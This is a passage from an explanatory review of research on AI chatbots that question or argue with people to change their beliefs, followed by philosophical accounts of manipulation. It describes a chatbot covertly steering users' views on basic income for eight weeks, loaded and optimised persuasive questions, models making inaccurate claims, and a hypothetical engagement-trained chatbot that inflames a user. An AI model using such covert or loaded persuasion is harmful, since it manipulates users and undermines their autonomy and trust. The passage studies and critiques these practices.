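Larger experiments at Stanford tested whether Socratic questioning makes people with extreme political views more moderate. The working paper *Beyond argumentation* reports two studies, with 5,000 participants in total, run on deliberation.io, a platform for research on public debate. In the first, on gun regulation and mental health, some participants had a Socratic dialogue with an AI that asked them to spell out the arguments for their view. Others wrote a reflective paragraph, talked to an AI that helped them manage their emotions, or had an AI correct their grammar. The Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions more than any of the other activities.

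The second study compared the dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter identification. People with extreme views again became more moderate. They also became more willing to donate across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments, which suggests that the change went beyond their ratings on a scale. The effect was largest for abortion, the issue on which supporters of the two parties initially agreed most. It was concentrated among people who started with little confidence, were easily swayed by party leaders, or rarely talked to anyone from the other party.

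Both studies are better evidence than the Chip study that questioning can soften beliefs, because they assigned people to groups at random. Any tendency of extreme ratings to drift towards the middle would therefore have affected the comparison groups too. However, *Beyond argumentation* reports only "mixed persistence" after one month, and very little effect on issues the conversations had not covered.

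The AI may have made some statements. *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025) registers a trial that appears to be the first of the two studies, since it has the same topic, platform and kinds of conversation. According to the registration, the AI "primarily asks open-ended, reflective questions" and gives no direct answers or opinions on the topic. That is close to using questions alone, but "primarily" would allow the AI to summarise answers or comment on them. The registration also estimates that the dialogue takes about two minutes, so the AI had little time to say much.

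People became more moderate after an AI asked for arguments supporting their own side, which is puzzling because Tesser's work and the failed replications of Fernbach both suggest the opposite. An analysis of the conversations found that people moderated by considering other perspectives more, and that the quality of their arguments did not account for the change. The follow-up questions may have led them to think about the other side even though the first request did not.

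The written task did not prompt people to consider the other side, since Braley's registration describes it as a paragraph of four or five sentences supporting the participant's own view. The Socratic dialogue might have beaten it because an AI can adapt its questions, or just because it asked about the other side. Meyer and colleagues gave one group a written task about doubts and found no advantage for the chatbot. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare the dialogue with a printed form that asks about the other side just as often.

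### A lesson in humility

Other researchers have tried to change how people hold their beliefs in general. Intellectual humility is the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong and open to revision, and psychologists usually treat it as a stable trait. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) randomly assigned 400 Americans to talk to GPT-4.1 either about intellectual humility or about an unrelated subject, such as firefighters or whether cats are better than dogs.

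The humility conversation had three stages of about four minutes each. Participants first explained the idea in their own words, then applied it to situations the AI gave them, and finally came up with their own examples. Before and after the conversation, they rated six statements about themselves, including "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong," on a seven-point scale.

Scores rose by 0.26 points in the humility group and by 0.07 in the control group. The 0.19-point difference is 0.46 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider a moderate effect. Two weeks later, among the 346 people with complete data, the difference was still 0.19 points. The standardised effect was slightly smaller, at 0.41, because it also depends on how much people's scores vary. None of the other chatbot studies in this section found an effect that stayed this steady after a delay.

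Mahjabin and Baten also counted how many people improved by more than measurement error could easily explain. They found 29 among the 200 people in the humility group and 9 among the 200 in the control group. The conversation tripled the rate of clear improvement, but about six in seven people in the humility group did not clearly improve.

This was a loose case, closer to a lesson than an interview. The AI was instructed to give a short response about humility at every turn, then ask one Socratic question. The stated goal was to help participants "reflect on and learn" three things: awareness of the limits of their knowledge, openness to opposing views, and willingness to revise beliefs in light of evidence. The effect of the questions cannot be isolated with this design, and Mahjabin and Baten say future studies should test the components separately.

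The questionnaire also closely matched the lesson. After twelve minutes on why it is good to revise beliefs in the light of evidence, participants rated the statement "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence." Some may have become more willing to reconsider, while others may have learned which answer a humble person gives. Mahjabin and Baten chose a questionnaire because they think a single behavioural test would mix humility up with other traits, such as politeness or curiosity. Their concern is fair, but the questionnaire doesn't show whether anybody in the study would have given up a mistaken belief more readily afterwards.

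### Better judgement or less confidence?

An influence is truth-sensitive to the degree that it weakens false beliefs more than true ones. Questioning that makes people doubt everything equally is not truth-sensitive, although it might still help people who are overconfident.

A common way to score a person's confidence in a belief is to square the difference between that confidence and 1 if the belief is true, or 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Being 80% confident scores 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if the belief is true and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if it is false. Suppose Ana and Ben each hold ten beliefs with 80% confidence. Eight of Ana's beliefs are true, so her confidence is about right, but only five of Ben's are. The table shows their average scores before questioning and after two kinds of questioning.

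| Person | Before | Confidence in all ten falls to 65% | Confidence in only the false ones falls to 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, eight true beliefs | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Ben, five true beliefs | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

Questioning that lowers all confidence equally makes Ben more accurate and Ana less accurate, while truth-sensitive questioning helps both. If a study records only a fall in confidence, we can't tell which kind of questioning it tested or whether its participants were more like Ana or Ben.

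The food group roughly indicates whether the questioning in the Chip study was sensitive to truth. Reservations about conspiracy theories reduced belief by 0.30 points more than reservations about food did. This difference wasn't significant, so Meyer and colleagues conclude that reflection weakens both kinds of belief about equally, and warn that it could weaken true ones. The warning is reasonable, but the difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.6 points, so the study doesn't establish that the effects were equal.

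The statements were also not chosen to test whether questioning weakens false beliefs more than true ones. *Conspiracy theory question wording* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024) lists seven of them. The claim that school shootings such as the one at Sandy Hook were staged is plainly false. Whether a "deep state" operates without oversight depends on what someone means by the term, and the claim about spicy food is also hard to classify. A better test would include real conspiracies, such as tobacco companies hiding what they knew about smoking, and check whether belief in these survived the same questions.

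More moderate beliefs aren't necessarily more accurate either. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) write in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that deliberation moves people towards "more moderate, considered positions". A position can be moderate without being considered, and some extreme positions are correct. People disagree about values as well as facts on abortion, so there is no agreed answer to check the views of participants in the Stanford experiments against. The results show that participants gave more thought to other perspectives, which may be valuable, but not that they became better at judging what is true.

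Li and colleagues come a little closer by measuring how well people argued afterwards. A language model scored each message in the group discussions for qualities such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. Groups whose members had talked to the AI Reflector scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those whose members had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those whose members had answered the written prompts. The benefit appeared mainly in groups whose members disagreed. Giving fuller reasons is a sign of better thinking, but people can argue well for a false claim, and the score did not measure accuracy.

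The clearest evidence that an AI's questions can improve people's judgement comes from a 2023 experiment by Valdemar Danry and colleagues at MIT. They showed 204 people short arguments about divisive social issues and asked whether each conclusion followed from the reason given. Some participants received no help, some received an AI's explanation of whether the argument was sound, and some received a question based on the same analysis. For example, if an argument claimed that street closures ruin shops because one shop had failed after a closure, the AI might ask whether one failure was enough to show this. The participants who received questions recognised flawed arguments better than either of the other groups.

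In the question condition, the AI did not tell people whether the argument was sound, so this is close to the strict case. However, each participant received single questions rather than a conversation, and asking whether a conclusion really follows can hint that it doesn't. If the questions had only made people suspicious of every argument, they would have caught more flawed arguments but also wrongly rejected more sound ones, so accuracy on sound arguments matters just as much.

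The researchers made sure that the AI in this experiment was always right about the logic, so its questions could draw attention to real flaws. An AI that had misjudged an argument might have asked equally sharp questions about a flaw that wasn't there. Such questions are only as reliable as the analysis behind them, which the user never sees.

Some questions can improve judgement even if the asker doesn't know the answer. In 2017 Daniel Walters, Fernbach and colleagues asked people to list what they didn't know about a question before saying how confident they were in their answer. This reduced confidence on subjects where people had been overconfident, but not where their confidence had been about right or too low. In the example above, it would have helped Ben without harming Ana. No AI took part, and the result may not carry over to political convictions, because the study used questions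 with correct answers that the researchers could check. But an assistant could ask Marta what she would need to find out before being sure how most customers reach the shops, without knowing the answer itself.

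## How questions compare with facts and arguments

An AI could have argued with Marta instead of questioning her, by giving her figures on trade and answering her objections. Researchers have tested this kind of persuasion on tens of thousands of people, and it often works. None of the experiments in this section included an AI that only asked questions, but several limited what the AI could state. Those experiments give a rough idea of how persuasive an AI can still be without facts.

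### Persuasion without evidence

The experiment closest to this comparison is in *Just the Facts*, by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4. When the AI argued against the theory with evidence, belief fell by an average of 10.9 points. In the "No Facts" condition, where the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by 3.8 points.

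| | Evidence allowed | "No Facts" |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in belief | 10.9 points | 3.8 points |
| People who went from above 50 to below it | 16.5% | 5.7% |
| Words the AI wrote per conversation | 1,226 | 829 |
| Factual claims per conversation | 26 | 7 |
| First messages that cited credible sources | 80% | 2% |
| First messages that appealed to empathy | 54% | 91% |

A questions-only AI might have less effect than the 3.8 points for the "No Facts" AI, which could still make assertions. The "No Facts" AI told people that their theory was false, and it used stories and comparisons to make the point. For example, it told a believer in a UFO cover-up that mysteries grow in the retelling, like the tales of hidden treasure that children hear, and that person's rating fell from 85 to 10.

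An AI that only asks questions might have more effect than the "No Facts" AI, because the latter's instructions banned "critical thinking" as well as evidence. The researchers elsewhere define critical thinking as encouraging people to question the logic and sources behind their beliefs, which is most of what a Socratic questioner does. The "No Facts" AI therefore had to avoid the most promising questions.

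Some of the 3.8 points may not be due to persuasion. In a second study, people who chatted with an AI about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs, lowered their ratings by 1.4 points. Subtracting this leaves 2.4 points, which is only a rough estimate because the second study used a newer model and a broader definition of a conspiracy belief.

The first study also includes a small test of an open-ended question. Most participants explained what had led them to the theory before they rated it, while a randomly chosen group rated it first. The average ratings were 80.5 and 82.5, so the question may have lowered belief by about 2 points, though the effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 5-point fall to a 1-point rise. The difference could also have arisen because the second group rated a shorter version of their theory. The question was written and had no follow-up, so a skilled questioner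 might have a larger effect.

The AI's restatement of each theory does not seem to have inflated the main result. Belief fell at least as much when people rated a statement that left out their own evidence.

Asking questions requires an exchange, whereas an AI can present evidence in one message. In the second study, a single message tailored to the person's reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. In the experiments on political issues described below, single untailored messages had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. The back-and-forth therefore contributed between about a fifth and a third of the conversations' effect, and some of that came from further arguments rather than questions.

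### Asking first and arguing later

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 AI models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. They gave each AI one of eight instructions on how to persuade. An AI told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, while one simply told to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. An AI told to use deep canvassing moved people significantly less than the one simply told to be persuasive.

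Deep canvassing began as a way of talking to voters on their doorsteps. In a 2016 experiment on prejudice against transgender people, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla had canvassers ask voters about a time when others had judged them for being different. The canvassers then encouraged voters to connect that experience with how transgender people are treated. Conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice for at least three months.

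The AI version was simpler. It drew out the person's views in detail before giving arguments. Conversations averaged seven turns, so each turn spent on this left one fewer for arguing. Human canvassers can also share personal experiences, which an AI doesn't have. The result suggests that asking is a poor substitute for arguing in a short text chat, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the questions, because the AI went on to argue.

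Across the eight instructions, persuasion rose by about 0.30 points for each extra claim that a fact-checker could look up. The average conversation contained 5.6 such claims and moved people by 9.4 points. If the relationship were linear, removing all the claims would reduce persuasion by only 1.7 points (5.6 × 0.30), to 7.7. However, an AI that makes no checkable claims can still assert things that no fact-checker could settle, such as "Pedestrians deserve a street of their own."

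The relationship may not be linear either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that persuasion closely followed the logarithm of the number of claims. On such a curve, going from 5 claims to 10 adds as much persuasion as going from 20 to 40, so removing the last few remaining claims would reduce persuasion by far more than 0.30 points each.

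Their study compared AI with human persuaders, including world champion debaters. The AI was more persuasive, even after the debaters had practised against it. But when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it was no more persuasive than the debaters. Its effect fell by about 30%, although it was still making arguments.

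The human persuaders said that in 71% of conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts. This is only weak evidence about questioning, because the persuaders chose their own approach and the analysis groups questions with stories.

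The factual claims in these experiments were often wrong. In the 2025 experiments, when researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the study with debaters, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The greater persuasive force of arguments is therefore no reason to think they leave people better informed than questions do.

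### Do questions about sources work best?

One result seems to favour questions. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), people debated controversial topics with GPT-4o, which took the opposite side. The person's stance changed 83% of the time when the AI made a "source-related inquiry", compared with 50% for logical appeals and 45% for questions about the topic itself.

The 83% covers only the 73 of 166 chatbot participants who had changed their opinion by the end. If the other 93 received such questions equally often and never shifted, the rate for everyone would be about 37%. The figure also counts shifts away from the AI's position. The AI decided when to ask these questions, so it may have asked them when people were already wavering. Overall, people who talked to a chatbot did not change their opinions significantly more than people who read a statement.

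The category's name is also misleading, because these questions did not ask where a belief had come from. The published example was about whether websites should check users' ages with identity documents. The AI said that having an outside organisation monitor the checks "could build trust", then asked what criteria the participant would consider essential for choosing one. The participant listed some and moved towards supporting the checks. The AI's question followed an assertion and presupposed that somebody would choose such an organisation. The example may show how a loaded question works, but it is not good evidence that asking about sources persuades people most.

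### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

These experiments required everyone to discuss a particular topic with an AI. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) examined more ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of it. Participants first used it for four weeks to get to know it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could bring the subject up naturally. It did not disclose that it was doing so.

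The covert chatbot moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the first effect corresponds to a shift in support of about 1 percentage point and the second to a shift of about 21.

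The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. When it did come up, the sentences about it usually totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even so, people in the group rated their chatbot as slightly more biased than a comparison group did, and were less willing to recommend it.

Timing accounts for some of the tenfold difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas many people in the covert group had last read about basic income days or weeks earlier. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening to bring up basic income within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations. This suggests that the effect faded quickly, but the comparison is imperfect because these people also differed from the others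 in what they chose to talk about.

Velez and colleagues tested arguments made in passing but did not test questions. A chatbot that asks questions might find more openings, because a follow-up question can introduce a subject the user hasn't mentioned. If someone asks for help with a household budget, the chatbot could ask what they would do with a guaranteed monthly payment. Users might find this as suspicious as an argument, but people who use an AI coach or interviewer expect it to choose what to ask about, so the lack of openings that limited the covert chatbot may matter less there.

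### Warnings and disclosure

A short warning can make people harder for an AI to persuade. In two experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), an AI tried to change the political views of 3,208 Americans. Some first read that AI models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may emphasise one side of an issue. Without the warning, views moved an average of 8.4 points out of 100 towards the AI's position. The warning reduced this change by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for made no significant difference. The warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI.

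Disclosure had a much smaller effect in *Just the Facts*. People who knew that the AI would try to talk them out of their conspiracy theory lowered their ratings by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 points among people who didn't know, and the difference was not significant. This may be because the instructions also described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental" and, unlike Orchinik and Rand's warning, gave people no reason to doubt its evidence. Warnings may also work better for political attitudes than for beliefs about facts, which Orchinik and Rand did not test.

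Neither experiment shows whether a warning would help against questions. A person told to watch for one-sided information could find nothing wrong in Marta's conversation, because the assistant made no statements. It would be more useful to warn people that a question can presuppose a claim, and that a series of questions can bring up reasons for only one side. Meyer and colleagues told the participants who talked to Chip that it would not state facts or opinions, which was closer to reassurance than to a warning.

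### Weak, or not properly tried?

One reading of this evidence is that questions are a weak tool for persuasion. Belief fell much less when the AI could not use evidence, and spending more of a conversation on listening made it less persuasive. People can also answer a question only with what they already know or can work out. If Marta has never seen any figures on trade, an open question will not give them to her.

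The other reading is that nobody in these experiments tried very hard to persuade people with questions. In the 2025 political experiments, the researchers trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the AI send that one. This raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9. Someone could use the same method to choose questions. Chip's designers gave it a gentle plan for reflection instead, so we can learn little from its modest results about how persuasive an AI would be if it selected questions for their effect.

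Loaded questions also complicate the comparison because they can convey new claims, as the trade question did to Marta. If making more claims makes an AI more persuasive, presupposed claims might have some of the same effect, but a program that counts only stated claims would miss them. In the robbery experiment, scripted questions alone increased false memories. This doesn't show that such questions can change political views, but it is a reason not to assume that all questions are weak.

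Open questions are probably less effective than evidence at bringing people to a chosen conclusion in one short conversation. How loaded questions compare with stated claims is much less certain.

### The missing trial

A direct trial would randomly assign people to discuss the same issues with the same AI model, under different rules about what the AI may say. It would need at least five groups.

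| Group | What the AI may do |
|---|---|
| Open questions | Ask questions that suggest no answer and presuppose nothing disputed |
| Any questions | Also ask leading and loaded questions |
| Short arguments | State facts and arguments in messages as short as the questions |
| Full arguments | State facts and arguments at any length |
| Unrelated chat | Talk about another subject without trying to persuade |

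The AI would have the same aim in the first four groups, such as increasing support for a street closure among half of the participants and reducing it among the other half. One group would get short arguments because questions are usually brief, and the study with debaters found that an AI is less persuasive when it has to write short messages. Without this group, researchers could mistake an effect of length for an effect of asking questions.

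A second program would need to check each message in the question groups before the participant saw it, and reject any that contained rhetorical questions, praise, summaries or words such as "correct". The researchers should also optimise the questions as carefully as the arguments. If they trained the AI to choose its most persuasive arguments but simply instructed it to ask questions, they could not tell which approach is stronger.

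To compare loaded questions with statements more exactly, the researchers could match their content. One person would read that trade rose by 5% in a town, and another would be asked why it rose by 5% there. Using true figures would avoid misinforming anyone. The researchers could later ask both people what happened to trade and whether they support the closure.

The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose that open questions move people by 3 points more than the unrelated chat, and that individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, close to what the published figures imply for the "No Facts" group. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, each group would need:

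2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 3² ≈ 392 people

Five groups of this size would take about 2,000 people. Testing whether the effect lasts would take many more. In the 2025 political experiments, conversations with GPT-4o kept roughly 40% of their effect after a month. If a 3-point effect shrank by the same proportion, detecting the remaining 1.2 points would take about 2,450 people per group, or more than 12,000 in all. That is a large study, but Hackenburg and colleagues recruited over six times as many people.

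## When prompting reflection becomes manipulation

Even if that trial showed that an assistant can win votes for a street closure by asking questions, it would not show that the assistant had wronged anyone, because good teachers also change minds this way. People who call an influence manipulation are usually criticising how it works on a person, whatever its result. Philosophers disagree about which influences count as manipulation, and most of their definitions assume a manipulator who wants something, but an AI may not want anything.

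### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, give an influential definition of manipulation as hidden influence, which people "aren't consciously aware of" and couldn't easily become aware of. People who don't know what somebody wants them to do can't take that into account when they decide, so they may act for that person's reasons while feeling that the decision is their own.

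Marta could see every question the assistant asked, but she didn't notice that it tested only one side of her view. She could have noticed by rereading the conversation, so whether the influence was hidden depends on what counts as "easily". Other philosophers care more about hidden aims. Radim Belohrad, for example, argues that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. On his account, an assistant that seemed to be helping Marta think while it worked to change her vote would be manipulating her, even if she understood its technique.

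In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk argues that some manipulation is done openly, against the view that manipulation is always hidden influence. In an example he borrows from Anne Barnhill, a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there, until she feels so guilty that she cancels her trip. She may know what he is doing. Defenders of the hidden-influence view reply that a person who can see the pressure has either been coerced or given in to a bad reason.

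Klenk's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation when the target notices it. Whether the question about trade was manipulative would then depend on whether Marta noticed the presupposition, even though the assistant did the same thing either way. Klenk adds that this view encourages governments to train the public to be more alert instead of regulating the manipulators. One way around this is to judge a practice by whether a reasonable person would expect it to influence people without their noticing, rather than by whether a particular target noticed.

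Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why this is hard to turn into a definition. Taken literally, the idea excludes guilt trips and peer pressure, and it would also exclude questions, because people have to think to answer them. But if it is broadened to cover every influence that isn't strictly rational, it includes dressing smartly for a job interview.

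Massimo Renzo's account of manipulation fits questions better. He thinks manipulators turn people's ability to respond to reasons against them, rather than bypassing it. Marta reasoned correctly about why trade might have risen, but she started from a claim she had no good grounds for accepting.

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating people means trying to make theirs fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if too much of it goes to something that matters little. The standard for attention is useful because a question can mislead without conveying anything false. Marta did get stuck in traffic twice in December, but she may have given those two trips more weight than they deserved.

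*Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the view as judging manipulators by what they think the standards are. On that reading, someone who sincerely but wrongly believed that trade had risen could ask Marta why it rose without manipulating her. Other philosophers judge by whether the belief really is faulty, but that seems to make any teacher who passes on an honest mistake a manipulator.

Klenk thinks someone can manipulate people without wanting them to make a mistake. In his definition, someone acts manipulatively if they aim to make a person do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether the method reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. A manipulator may even offer good reasons. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, cites Moti Gorin's example of a politician who uses rational arguments only because they seem the best way to win the election.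 Klenk used to call this attitude carelessness, but now calls it indifference, because many manipulators plan very carefully.

Under Klenk's definition, manipulation isn't always wrong. A parent who gets a small child to put on a coat by making it a game, without trying to show the child why coats are useful, would count as acting manipulatively but has probably done nothing bad. Shlomo Cohen goes further in a 2025 book, arguing that manipulation has no strict definition and isn't typically bad, since people use mild forms of it to put each other at ease. The dispute continues, and the Journal of Practical Ethics scheduled four articles by Noggle and Cohen for September 2026.

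### Can an AI manipulate without intending to?

Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation requires an attempt to lead someone astray, and Susser and colleagues think the influence must be intentionally hidden. If an AI has no intentions, neither account applies to it directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests different versions of a website and keeps whichever produces the most sales or votes. Such an algorithm could settle on tactics that people would call manipulation if a person had chosen them.

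Some philosophers could respond to such cases by saying that manipulation never required an intention, or that it does and the algorithm therefore isn't manipulating anyone. Others say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or that their influence is only "manipulation-like". One could also hold the designers responsible for not taking enough care.

Klenk defines manipulation by the function of the influence rather than the manipulator's intention. Making a subscription hard to cancel on a website has the function of keeping subscribers, even if nobody at the company set out to trap them. A video recommender may likewise select whatever keeps people watching, regardless of whether the video gives them a good reason to watch.

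To apply this to a chatbot, we would need to know why it asks one question rather than another. Klenk suggests comparing the method someone used with the one they would have chosen to reveal reasons. An assistant trying to reveal reasons would probably have asked Marta when she had found it useful to drive into town. It would also have found out whether trade had risen before asking her why it had.

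Klenk acknowledges that this approach could class too many generative AI systems as manipulative. Developers train language models to predict text and then to produce replies that score well. A reply can score well without revealing anyone's reasons. If everything such a model writes is manipulation, we can't use the word to decide which models to worry about.

In many practical cases, though, a person has an intention. Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate by aiming to get their way and being reckless about how they do it. If a council told an assistant to increase support for the closure and left it to find questions that worked, the council would fit her description well, whether or not the assistant had any intention of its own.

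### Whose answer is it?

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates questions an enslaved boy about geometry. He then asks Meno, who owns the boy, whether any of the opinions the boy expressed were not his own, and Meno says they all were the boy's own. People who want AI to ask more questions often make a similar appeal to autonomy, meaning a person's capacity to govern their own life by their own reasons. In its simplest form, the argument has four premises:

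1. In a questions-only dialogue, the person supplies all the answers.
2. People who supply all the answers reach any new belief by their own reasoning.
3. An influence that works through people's own reasoning respects their autonomy.
4. An influence that respects people's autonomy is not manipulation.

If all four are true, a questions-only dialogue can't manipulate anyone.

A person's answer can contain less of their own thinking than it seems to. Marta explained for herself why trade had risen, but the claim that it had risen came from the question. She also agreed that the street would be more pleasant without cars, but that idea came from the question too.

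She also didn't choose the questions. The assistant had to ask about something, so some influence was unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse choosing questions in order to mislead. Defenders of nudges, which are small design choices that steer people without restricting their options, also argue that influence is unavoidable, since a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded subway train. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but a man still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

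People reach the new belief only partly by their own reasoning. Marta didn't work out for herself that trade had risen, and she might later forget that she got the idea from a question, as eyewitnesses sometimes seem to. If she also finds her own reasons more convincing than other people's, a claim she has explained for herself could be harder to give up than one she had simply read.

In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that people who repeatedly use an AI to put their values into words may adopt its framing and vocabulary instead of finding their own. They are mainly concerned about summaries, which a questions-only assistant doesn't write, but questions also supply vocabulary. If an assistant always asks Marta about "car-free streets" and never about "road closures", she may start using its phrase without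 deciding to.

A better way to test whether a belief is Marta's own is to ask if she would keep it after learning how she acquired it. The philosopher John Christman has proposed a similar test for desires. If Marta learned that the assistant had no information about other towns, she would probably stop believing that trade had risen there. She would still believe that the December traffic was bad, but she might give it less weight once she learned that the assistant had asked only about bad trips.

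The remaining two premises depend on what autonomy means. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation doesn't undermine autonomy, because the target still makes a choice. If making a choice is enough for autonomy, then questions respect it, but so does much manipulation, and the fourth premise is false. If autonomy also requires that nobody has interfered with the person's grasp of their reasons, the fourth premise is more plausible, but the third is false, because Renzo's manipulator interferes by using the person's own reasoning. The argument seems to work only if "autonomy" has a different meaning in each premise.

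The argument does support a weaker claim, that answering a question gives people a chance to notice what they think and why, which they wouldn't get from an assistant that just announced a conclusion. That chance is much more valuable if they can challenge the question as easily as they can answer it.

### Six questioners

The four accounts often disagree about particular cases. Each entry in the table shows whether the questioner is manipulating the person who answers. The entries use a literal reading of "bypassing reason" and Noggle's 1996 account. The campaign invented the pollster's accusation.

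| Questioner | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Noggle | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates with the boy | No | No | No | No |
| Tutor who knows the answer | No | No | No | Only if indifferent to whether the student sees why |
| Therapist | No | No | Only if aiming at a belief the therapist thinks unfounded | Only if indifferent to whether the client sees why |
| Undisclosed street epistemologist | Yes | No | Not if sincere | Not if the questions are meant to reveal reasons |
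| Push pollster | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot trained for engagement | Unclear | No | Unclear | Yes |

Socrates starts with a square whose sides are two feet long, and asks the boy for the side of a square with twice the area. The boy suggests four feet, which gives an area of sixteen square feet instead of eight. He then tries three feet, which gives nine, and admits that he doesn't know. Socrates draws the diagonal of the original square and asks about a square built on it. This square consists of four triangles, each half the size of the original square, so its area is eight square feet.

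Socrates's questioning was hardly neutral. He knew the answer, drew the diagonal himself, and told the boy what it was called. But the boy could count the triangles, so he didn't have to take anything on trust. That is the main reason he wasn't manipulated, and a better one than Meno's claim that all the opinions were the boy's own. The boy was in no position to refuse, which is a serious wrong but a different one from manipulation.

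Meno may have more reason to object than the boy. Socrates uses the demonstration to persuade Meno that learning is remembering what the soul knew before birth. The boy's success doesn't show that, since he might have worked out the answer from the drawing. The same questions helped the boy see a proof and encouraged Meno to accept a doctrine they didn't support.

Students expect tutors to know the answer, so a tutor who knows it doesn't need to hide anything. Klenk's account still separates good tutors from bad ones. A tutor might ask, "Is it seven?", then "Are you sure?", then "Could it be eight?", until the student writes down eight without understanding why. If the tutor only wanted the right answer on the page, this would be poor teaching and, in Klenk's morally neutral sense, manipulation.

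Therapists use Socratic questioning to help clients examine distressing thoughts. If a client is convinced that a friend hates her because he hasn't replied to a message, the therapist might ask what else could explain it. In 1993, the psychologist Christine Padesky argued to fellow cognitive therapists that they should use questions to guide discovery rather than to change clients' minds. A therapist who has already decided that the friend is just busy may be steering the client towards a comforting belief with no better support than the upsetting one, and she didn't agree to that by starting therapy.

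The hardest case is a street epistemologist who hides his aim. He says he is just curious about what people believe, but he hopes to make them doubt it. The method's name comes from Peter Boghossian's 2013 book *A Manual for Creating Atheists*, and many people would want to know that a stranger had such an aim before discussing their faith with him. His questions are fair, however, and he sincerely thinks they expose weak reasons. He isn't manipulating anyone on Noggle's and Klenk's accounts, but he is on the hidden-influence view.

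The hidden-influence view seems right that the stranger is wrong to hide the aim here. A believer who knew it might have declined the conversation, asked a friend to join in, or questioned the stranger's beliefs in return. The stranger has taken away those options, even if the believer ends up with better-supported views. Chip's participants were in a better position because the researchers told them they would be reflecting on their beliefs with a chatbot.

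The push pollster is manipulative on three of the four accounts, because the survey is a pretence, the campaign knows the accusation is false, and it chose the question only for its effect on votes. The fourth account, taken literally, requires manipulation to bypass reason completely, which excludes this case because the voter understands the question and thinks about it. An account that excludes push polls is of little use for judging questions, so this result in the table counts heavily against the literal version.

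Finally, suppose developers train a chatbot to keep people talking, and it learns that users write more when it asks about their grievances. Marta mentions the closure, and the chatbot asks when the council last ignored her. She talks for half an hour and leaves angrier with the council. On Klenk's account, the chatbot has manipulated her into continuing the conversation, because its training rewarded questions for increasing engagement rather than for revealing reasons. The change in her opinion is an unplanned side effect, so the developers could truthfully say they never tried to influence her politics.

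Some of these differences come from the relationship between the two parties. Patricia Greenspan suggests that when manipulation is wrong, it violates the terms of a relationship. A student expects a tutor to lead, while a voter expects a pollster to record opinions without changing them. People have had little time to develop shared expectations of chatbots, and one chatbot may act as a tutor, a counsellor and an interviewer in the same afternoon. Marta may think the chatbot is impartial when the council has set it up to campaign.

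### Asking with an opinion

People who aren't neutral may still ask questions. Turning each step of an argument into a question can expose a misunderstanding that someone arguing directly might discover only after presenting the whole case. Suppose Marta's neighbour Idris supports the closure and thinks the bakery will be fine, so he asks her how its customers get there. She tells him that it earns half its income from wedding cakes, which people collect by car. He asked in order to change her mind, but he has learned of a weakness in his own view.

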